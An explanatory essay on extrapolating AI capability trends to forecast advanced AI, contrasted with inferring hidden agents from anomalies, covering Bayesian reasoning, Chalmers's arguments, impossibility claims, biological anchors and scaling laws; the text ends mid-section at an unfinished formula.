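# Extrapolating AI capability trends as evidence that advanced AI will arrive, and how this differs from inferring a hidden agent from anomalies

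## Two kinds of argument: continuing a trend and explaining an anomaly

Trend extrapolation means projecting a measured series beyond its last data point, on the assumption that whatever has driven it so far will continue to drive it. In AI, the main series are the computing power used to train a model, models' test scores, and the length of the tasks they can finish. All three have risen along fairly regular curves for years, and many people conclude from this that AI able to do most of what human minds do is on its way.

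In an inference from anomalies, someone has data that known causes don't seem to explain, and concludes that an unseen cause exists now because it would explain the data. Sometimes the supposed cause is a hidden agent, such as a spirit or a visitor from another planet. A hidden agent is a being or system with goals of its own that supposedly exists already but that nobody has directly observed. A familiar example is inferring alien visitors from UFO reports.

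Critics of AI forecasts have for years likened the belief that advanced AI is coming to belief in UFOs. That comparison is easier to judge after seeing ordinary examples of both kinds of argument.

### A child's height and a hole in the flour bag

A girl measures 115 centimetres on her sixth birthday, then 121, 127 and 133 on the next three. The roller coaster she wants to ride admits children from 140 centimetres. At six centimetres a year she will stand at 139 when she turns ten and 145 when she turns eleven, so her parents tell her she can ride soon after her tenth birthday. Their argument has this form:

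1. A quantity has risen steadily over a run of measurements.
2. Whatever made it rise will go on.
3. So it will probably reach a given level, at about a given time.

This is a good argument for the next year or two, but the same arithmetic gives her a height of 259 centimetres at thirty. Nothing in the four measurements rules that out. Her parents rule it out because they know that other people's children stop growing in their teens. So the argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the measurements alone cannot establish.

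The parents also have an easier task than AI forecasters, because the roller coaster's height requirement and their pencil marks on the door frame use the same unit. Nobody knows the test score, or the amount of computing power, at which AI matches human experts.

The other kind of argument explains an anomaly. One morning a man finds a hole in a bag of flour in his kitchen cupboard. The bag was whole the night before, and he hasn't touched it since. A mouse would explain the hole, so he probably has a mouse.

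1. Someone has observed something odd.
2. The causes known to be at work do not seem to account for it.
3. An unseen agent would account for it.
4. So the agent probably exists.

People catch real mice by reasoning this way. But the man may have left an ordinary cause off his list, such as the sharp bracket at the back of the shelf. The third step is also very easy to satisfy, because an imaginary agent with the right wishes and powers can explain any observation. A ghost that likes flour would also explain the hole. It takes a little probability theory to show why we should believe in the mouse and not the ghost, and that comes after the AI forecast.

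### What "advanced AI" means, and how much of it exists

Advanced AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. The definition excludes physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to fix a sink. It also does not require a system far more capable than any human, which is what most writers mean by "superintelligence".

The more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and it has no settled meaning. Tech Policy Press' *The myth of AGI* criticizes people for picking definitions that suit their business or ideology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at 100 billion dollars in profit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization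 RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in use. The closest to advanced AI is "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which requires systems to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A less demanding definition, "high-level machine intelligence", requires only the level of a typical human in most professions.

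The choice greatly affects any forecast. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is wide for a difference in framing, even though the second phrase suggests a bigger change.

Part of what the forecasters predicted has already happened. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on largely software tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines,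 the best score that Sarma and colleagues could report in early 2026 was 37 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2 percent with tools.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than many experts expected. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

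AI systems do not yet meet the "nearly all" part of the definition. A system can prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for 160 years and still write a research memo that a manager would reject. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

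### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

The girl in the example grows by the same amount each year. Most AI series grow by the same *percentage*, which leads to much larger numbers. The usual way to state such growth is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months. It reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 64 after three and 1,024 after five. In general, with a starting value N₀ and a doubling time T, the value after a time t is

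N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Forecasters mostly use the formula backwards. They choose a target, count the doublings needed to reach it, and multiply by the doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks takes five doublings. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, five doublings take about 35 months. At the 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026, they take 18 months.

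Yearly growth rates can be converted to doubling times in the same way. According to figures in the RAND report, training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, has grown four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. Fourfold growth a year is a doubling every six months, and sixfold growth is a doubling about every four and a half months.

Such a series is hard to read on an ordinary graph. If the vertical axis has to reach 1,024, the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 sit too close to the bottom to tell apart. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much of the axis as the step from 10 to 100. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Anyone can extend the line with a ruler and read off the date when it would reach a given value.

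Extending a trend with a ruler on logarithmic paper looks safer than it is. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined (going from 8 to 16 adds eight, while going from 1 to 8 adds seven), so a short extension of the line can represent more change than everything measured so far. Small errors in the slope also grow. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 1,024, while one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 380, even though the two lines lie close together on logarithmic paper.

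### Priors, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Back to the mouse and the ghost. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for the hypothesis against four chances for its being false, or a probability of 20 percent. The rule needs two inputs. The prior is how probable the hypothesis is before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

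odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose one old kitchen in five has a mouse, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and that a hole turns up in a flour bag in 60 percent of weeks with a mouse and 5 percent of weeks without one. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so after finding the hole the man can be 75 percent sure he has a mouse.

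The ghost explains the hole just as well, so its likelihood ratio is also 12. If the prior odds of a flour-eating ghost are one to a million, the odds afterwards are 12 to a million, or about 1 to 83,000. The conclusion is completely different, and all of the difference comes from the prior.

Weak evidence can add up, however. *Bayesian approach*, an online essay that compares the existence of UFOs with the future creation of AI, uses the example of twenty pieces of evidence that each have a 60 percent chance of being true. If that means each has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, their combined ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which the essay rounds to 3,000 to 1. With prior odds of one to a million, the hypothesis would still have only about a 1 in 300 chance of being true. The multiplication also assumes that the twenty items are independent. If twenty witnesses all saw the same bright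 planet on the same evening, the combined ratio for their reports stays near 1.5.

Applying Bayes' rule to trends shows a different weakness. Take two hypotheses about the girl: that she will grow six centimetres a year for life, and that she will do so until her teens and then stop. Both predict exactly the heights on the door frame, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the measurements don't change the odds. Similarly, a steady AI curve is strong evidence against the idea that progress has already stopped, but it doesn't show whether progress will continue or flatten next year. To judge that, a forecaster needs other knowledge about what drives the growth.

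### Why people compare the two

Both arguments conclude that a powerful nonhuman intelligence either exists already, in the argument from anomalies, or will exist, in the argument from AI trends. People who believe either conclusion can't produce the intelligence for inspection, and both arguments sound bizarre to an outsider.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared arguments for superintelligence to those of a UFO cult in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagined people in funny robes coming to the door and announcing that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Taking the "inside view" means examining their arguments, which may persuade the listener within an hour. On the "outside view", the listener ignores the content and considers who is talking and how, and the visitors look like a cult. Cegłowski thought the arguments for superintelligence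 were poor on the inside view as well, but held that even a listener who could not refute them had reason to hesitate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply grants that a cranky appearance is evidence against a claim, but argues that this evidence loses most of its force once the listener has heard the reasons for the claim. It compares two odd-looking people, one who expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a hundred years and has no good argument, and one who expects AGI within a hundred years and does have a good argument, and it argues that they should not be treated alike. It adds that someone who bet against the Wright brothers because many earlier people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost the bet. In Bayesian terms, MIRI and Cegłowski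 disagree about how far an argument should move a low prior when the listener knows that clever people can argue well for false things.

In Cegłowski's story, the people in robes predict that a UFO will arrive, and nobody infers a hidden visitor from strange lights. The story compares AI forecasts to prophecy, and much of the later criticism does the same. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, likened the expectation of superintelligent AI to religious claims of an impending apocalypse. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) traces the movements behind the AI race and finds that one of them hopes to fulfill most of what religions promise.

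In the MIT Technology Review feature *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to belief in UFOs and conspiracy theories, while conceding that the analogy is imperfect. Heaven's main charge is that believers let nothing count against the belief. Heaven says that when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, believers moved their dates back and carried on. Heaven also quotes Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, as saying that AGI, unlike the computer or the internet, does not exist, and that there is really no evidence it is coming. By the definition of advanced AI given above, the first statement still holds in December 2026. The second is true only if a long and steady rise in what AI can do is no evidence about what it will do next, which people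 who extrapolate the curves deny.

*Bayesian approach* comes closest to comparing AI with a hidden agent in the strict sense. Its UFO hypothesis is that an unknown intelligence is on Earth now. Its AI hypothesis is that a program will surpass humans in every intellectual activity by many orders of magnitude this century, which is a much stronger claim than that advanced AI will arrive. The essay gives the AI hypothesis a higher prior probability but credits the UFO hypothesis with more direct evidence, in the form of thousands of observations that are each worth very little. Most scientists reject this evidence, which Skeptic's *Why UAPs?* describes as grainy videos, blurry photographs and anecdotes about lights in the sky. The essay argues that there can be no direct evidence for the AI hypothesis because the event is in the future, so believers point to faster computers and to programs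 that recognize images and play games. Since the essay was written, programs have also begun to do research mathematics.

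## The argument that advanced AI will eventually arrive

The girl's parents needed only two premises, partly because nobody can vote to stop a child from growing. The argument for advanced AI needs four:

1. AI capability has risen with inputs that people can identify, mainly computing power, data and research effort.
2. Those inputs, or substitutes for them, will keep growing.
3. No insurmountable barrier lies between present systems and advanced AI.
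4. Nothing will stop the work for good.

If all four hold, advanced AI will arrive at some point.

The first premise describes the past, and the curves support it well. It includes inputs because an unexplained rise could end without warning. The second premise is about money, electricity and chips, which are all limited, though "or substitutes" allows for better algorithms to make up for a shortage. The curves support the last two premises much less. Past test scores can't reveal a barrier that AI has yet to reach, and whether people keep building AI depends on their decisions.

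### "Eventually" and "by 2035"

"Advanced AI will arrive by 2035" is a much stronger claim than "advanced AI will arrive". Anyone who names a year has to know roughly how fast the inputs will grow, how much capability each increase adds, and how much capability is enough. Someone who says only "eventually" can be wrong about all three and still be right about arrival. Investment could collapse in 2028 and recover in 2060, or today's methods could fail and a different one replace them. Forecast dates are much less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart.

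Many objections to AI forecasts concern only the date. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, pointed out that machine learning has seen many short-lived trends, that data and computing power were getting more expensive, and that investors might lose their enthusiasm. These were fair reasons to expect a delay, although progress has continued for three years since. O'Shaughnessy also warned that reliable systems may need fundamental breakthroughs, which may never come however much money is spent looking for them. That objection does count against "eventually", because it contradicts the third premise.

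The weaker claim, that advanced AI will eventually arrive, sets no deadline, so its proponents can never be proved wrong. Heaven's complaint that believers move their dates back and carry on fully applies to it. Years without advanced AI should still lower a reasonable person's confidence, but only slowly.

### Brains, evolution and extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that advanced AI would eventually arrive, but he did not base his argument on trend curves. In *The Singularity* (2010), he called hardware extrapolation a poor guide because he thought that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its probability before 2100 at over one half.

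By "AI", Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged entirely by its behaviour. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the heart and the liver seem to be. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries.

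Chalmers considers several objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can carry out. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside, since a machine that produced the outputs of a great scientist would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The objection he takes most seriously is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this, but does not regard the matter as settled.

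The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a serious weakness in this argument in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our own existence is little evidence either way. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. In a second paper also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers conceded enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest his case mainly on emulation. He guessed there that simulating brain cells and their connections would take until the end of this century, with another century for the remaining structure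 of the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings.

An average human falls well short of advanced AI, which has to match experts in nearly every field. To argue that AI will pass the human level, Chalmers uses the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A modest improvement on the human level is enough, so the method need not be extendible without limit. Emulation could also lead to advanced AI if engineers copied a leading expert in every field and ran the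 copies together.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He avoids defining it as anything that prevents the outcome, because that would make the conclusion trivially true. Anyone who wants to drop the condition needs the fourth premise, and has to say how likely a defeater is.

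### A calculation with two yearly chances

Suppose that advanced AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and that the work has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping for good. Each year then ends in one of three ways: arrival (3 percent), a permanent stop (0.5 percent), or neither (96.5 percent), in which case the same chances apply again the next year. The chance that advanced AI ever arrives is the sum over all years:

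0.03 × (1 + 0.965 + 0.965² + …) = 0.03 / 0.035 ≈ 86 percent

The same result follows from considering only the year in which either arrival or a permanent stop occurs. Arrival is six times as likely as a permanent stop in that year, so it comes first in six cases out of seven, or about 86 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is impossible, the probability of arrival falls to 0.9 × 86 percent, or about 77 percent.

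The table shows what happens to the chance of arrival under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 51% | 83% | 86% |
| 1.5% | 0.25% | 31% | 71% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 21% | 52% | 67% |
| 3%, with a 10% chance that it is impossible | 0.5% | 45% | 75% | 77% |

Halving both yearly chances cuts the 25-year figure from 51 to 31 percent but doesn't change the chance of eventual arrival in the last column, which depends only on the ratio of the yearly chances. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about whether advanced AI will eventually arrive.

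All these inputs are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. The yearly chance of arrival is surely not constant, because it should rise as systems improve and fall if investment declines. The two chances also affect each other, because people are more likely to ban a technology when it is about to succeed and frightens them. And if there is no chance of a permanent stop, even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of arrival makes eventual arrival certain, simply because the model allows unlimited time, regardless of any facts about AI.

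The chance that advanced AI is impossible should also change as time passes. After 50 years with neither an arrival nor a stop, Bayes' rule would raise it from 10 percent to about 34 percent. The claim that advanced AI will eventually arrive can therefore become less credible even if no one refutes it.

### The case that it is impossible

A figure like 10 percent might come from arguments against the third premise. The most sweeping is from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who have argued since 2022 that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates their argument. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. The human brain in its surroundings is a complex system, which in their technical sense means, among other things, that it is never in equilibrium, depends on context and has no fixed set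 of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially, so no program can reproduce what these systems do.

Landgrebe and Smith's main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who gets one good toss and one bad one is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting wealth, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Over many rounds, almost every player loses nearly everything, even though the average keeps growing. They argue that machine learning fails in a similar way, because its mathematical guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution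 as the training data, and human life keeps producing cases that do not.

Rapaport (2024) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this falls far short of establishing impossibility. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems defeat any "known" type of model and any "existing" form of mathematics, which leaves room for new ones. Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer. Landgrebe and Smith now say they do not think people can ever create the mathematics required, even with the help of computers, but they have no proof of this prediction.

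They also answer the emulation argument directly, saying that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require specifying the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. That is true, but Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* makes a related objection, that the case against emulation switches between copying one particular brain and producing a system of the same type. Weather models can produce realistic weather even though they can't predict whether it will rain in Zagreb on a given afternoon three months from now. Similarly, a machine would not need to reproduce any actual person's next thought in order to think like a person.

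Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they agree that the brain copes with new situations without preparation. So at least one physical object does what they say no machine can do, and evolution produced it without any mathematical model. To defend their claim, they have to explain why engineers could never make another such object by trial and error.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict in their paper that tests built from truly new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out six weeks after the paper's date, and no training data contained it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has explicit rules and that their argument is about open-ended situations. This reply would save their theory, but it would also concede that machines can do a large share of the intellectual work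 in the definition of advanced AI.

### The case that it is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a computer could have human-level cognition in principle. They argue that nobody can get there by training on human data, because the task is intractable: the time it takes grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could ever finish.

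Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. The proof connects this task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver of the puzzle gets examples with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true.

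Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The labels would be predictable only if the program beat chance. This test would be a fast solution to a puzzle that has none, so the learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

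The flaw is in the word "always". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires a method to work on every set of data that a computer can generate quickly, including data scrambled by a cipher, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour, which is full of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels of photographs", the same proof would imply that learning to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and leaves open that human behaviour might be too hard to learn for some other reason.

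A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), uses the evolutionary argument against claims of this kind. A physical process on Earth has produced beings that use language. If no physical process can do that in a feasible amount of time, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that computer scientists are wrong, but notes that an observer selection effect could explain the unlikely event. Shulman and Bostrom found the same gap in Chalmers's version of the argument.

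Even a repaired theorem would rule out only one route to advanced AI, because brain emulation and artificial evolution do not learn from samples of human behaviour. Advanced AI also does not have to resemble people, since the definition requires only that it do the work at least as well as experts. These replies refute the claim to a proof, but they leave the third premise likely rather than proven. A reader who finds Landgrebe and Smith persuasive enough to put the probability of impossibility at 30 percent would still get a 60 percent probability of eventual arrival from the two-hazard calculation.

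### Slowing down and stopping

Chalmers's "active prevention" became a practical proposal in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call within days. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

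None of this would defeat the argument for eventual arrival, because the proposals are for a short delay. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the September essay says that "progress will still seem fast".

In the two-hazard calculation, even a long delay has a very different effect from a permanent stop. Suppose every country halts the work for 20 years and then resumes, and the yearly 0.5 percent chance of a permanent stop continues throughout. The chance of advanced AI within 25 years drops from 51 to 13 percent, but the chance that it ever arrives drops only from 86 to 78 percent.

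A permanent, deliberate halt to AI development would have to bind every country and every later generation, including people who no longer knew the reasons for it. It would also become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper. It might still be possible, for example under a world government stable enough to keep a ban in place for centuries. A catastrophe could also stop AI development permanently, without anyone's agreement, but only if civilization never recovered. Chalmers gives the example of a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. If people later rebuilt, such a war would only delay advanced AI.

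A pause could even make eventual arrival more likely, because AI itself could cause some of the disasters that might end AI research for good. If a five-year pause gave people time to halve the yearly chance of a permanent stop, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, the chance that advanced AI ever arrives would rise from 86 to about 90 percent.

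## Extrapolating computing power and scaling laws

The oldest way to predict when advanced AI will arrive is to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match a human mind, then extend the trend in computing prices until someone can afford that much. The forecast does not depend on what machines can do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made such an estimate in 1998. He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion in images, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. This gave about 100 trillion calculations a second, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s. He was right about the computers, since a high-end graphics card for video games now runs at about that speed. But a fast computer still needs a program, and developers now produce AI programs by training them, which itself takes a large amount of computation.

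### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is defined by its effects rather than its skill, so it differs from advanced AI, though Cotra had in mind a model that could do almost everything remote workers do.

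Her main estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute = F × H × n

F is the number of calculations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds must pass before it is possible to measure whether a change made the model better or worse. The last number, n, is how many periods of length H the training needs. It depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model has. Cotra assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

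She was least sure about H. A model learning to finish sentences gets feedback at every word, while one learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for years. Because H could be anything from one second to several years, her median for the training compute ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ calculations.

Cotra also considered other ways of reading a requirement off biology, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarizes them as follows.

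| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
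| Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these suggest | – | 10% |

The evolution figure treats the average ancestor as a roundworm and assumes that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time.

To get from a threshold to a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computing power every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these give about 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, or roughly 2.5-fold annual growth. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴, the row with the most weight, takes 38 doublings, or 29 years at that pace,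 which points to 2049.

This shortcut leaves out the other rows, the ceilings on the trends and the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025, but its result is close to hers. Her full calculation gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

Holden Karnofsky defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific complaints about it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued it for the range of dates it made plausible. This is a sensible way to read the table, because its rows differ by a factor of ten trillion.

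In 2022 Cotra moved her median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She had found that her figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that error accounts for only about two and a half years. Most of the change came from other revisions, chiefly a lower bar for what the AI must be able to do, since she now thought that automating AI research would be enough. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she wrote that the software forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

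### The number that threw the forecast off

The biggest error in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, not the roundworms that critics mocked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a review by John Crox, compares the assumed growth rates with later measurements. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Adjusted for better algorithms, the computing power available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

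The 38 doublings would take 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, ending in 2041, but only 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, ending in 2031. Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by putting the new rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research.

Cotra had taken the algorithm figure mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. She also said that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image test was an easy one.

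Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by almost eight years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but by only three at 10.7-fold. So a forecaster can be very uncertain about what the brain computes and still get a fairly narrow range of dates, provided the growth rates hold and some threshold in the table is roughly right.

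Nobody has tested that last condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that comparisons with the brain reveal little about what an engineered system needs, and that a new method would probably make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has happened so far and that progress has stayed smooth and measurable, but concedes that the anchors may be plausible by luck. The corrected date of 2030 fits what many people now expect, but agreement between forecasts does not show that they are correct. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models of this type now fall in the 2030s.

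### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 5,000 times as many as GPT-3's.

Much of this growth comes from higher spending. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies that the cost of the largest models grows 2.8-fold a year. An Epoch study reproduced by the Longterm Wiki gives 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Training compute grows faster than cost because a dollar buys more calculations every year. Spending has continued to rise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

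Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the computing power the old algorithms would have needed to get the same result.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7½ months |
| Effective compute (5 × 3) | 15× | 3 months |

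The 15-fold figure is higher than Astral Codex Ten's 10.7 because Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6-fold growth in training compute, an estimate that accounts for companies' plans for the next few years. The efficiency figure is the least certain number in the table. The Longterm Wiki gives Epoch's range as a doubling every six to twelve months, so effective compute could be growing between eightfold and 24-fold a year.

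Multiplying the two factors is also a little suspect, because it assumes they are independent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the value of one well-known improvement, a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text. The rule saved a factor of 1.75 in computing power for a model the size of GPT-2, and a factor of 4 for PaLM, a far larger model. Some of the gain credited to better algorithms therefore appears only at large scale, and would shrink if computing power stopped growing.

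### What ten times more of everything buys

Growth in inputs matters only if larger inputs produce better models. Scaling laws are the main evidence that they do. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute.

The error here is the loss. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e^1.94 ≈ 7).

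Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

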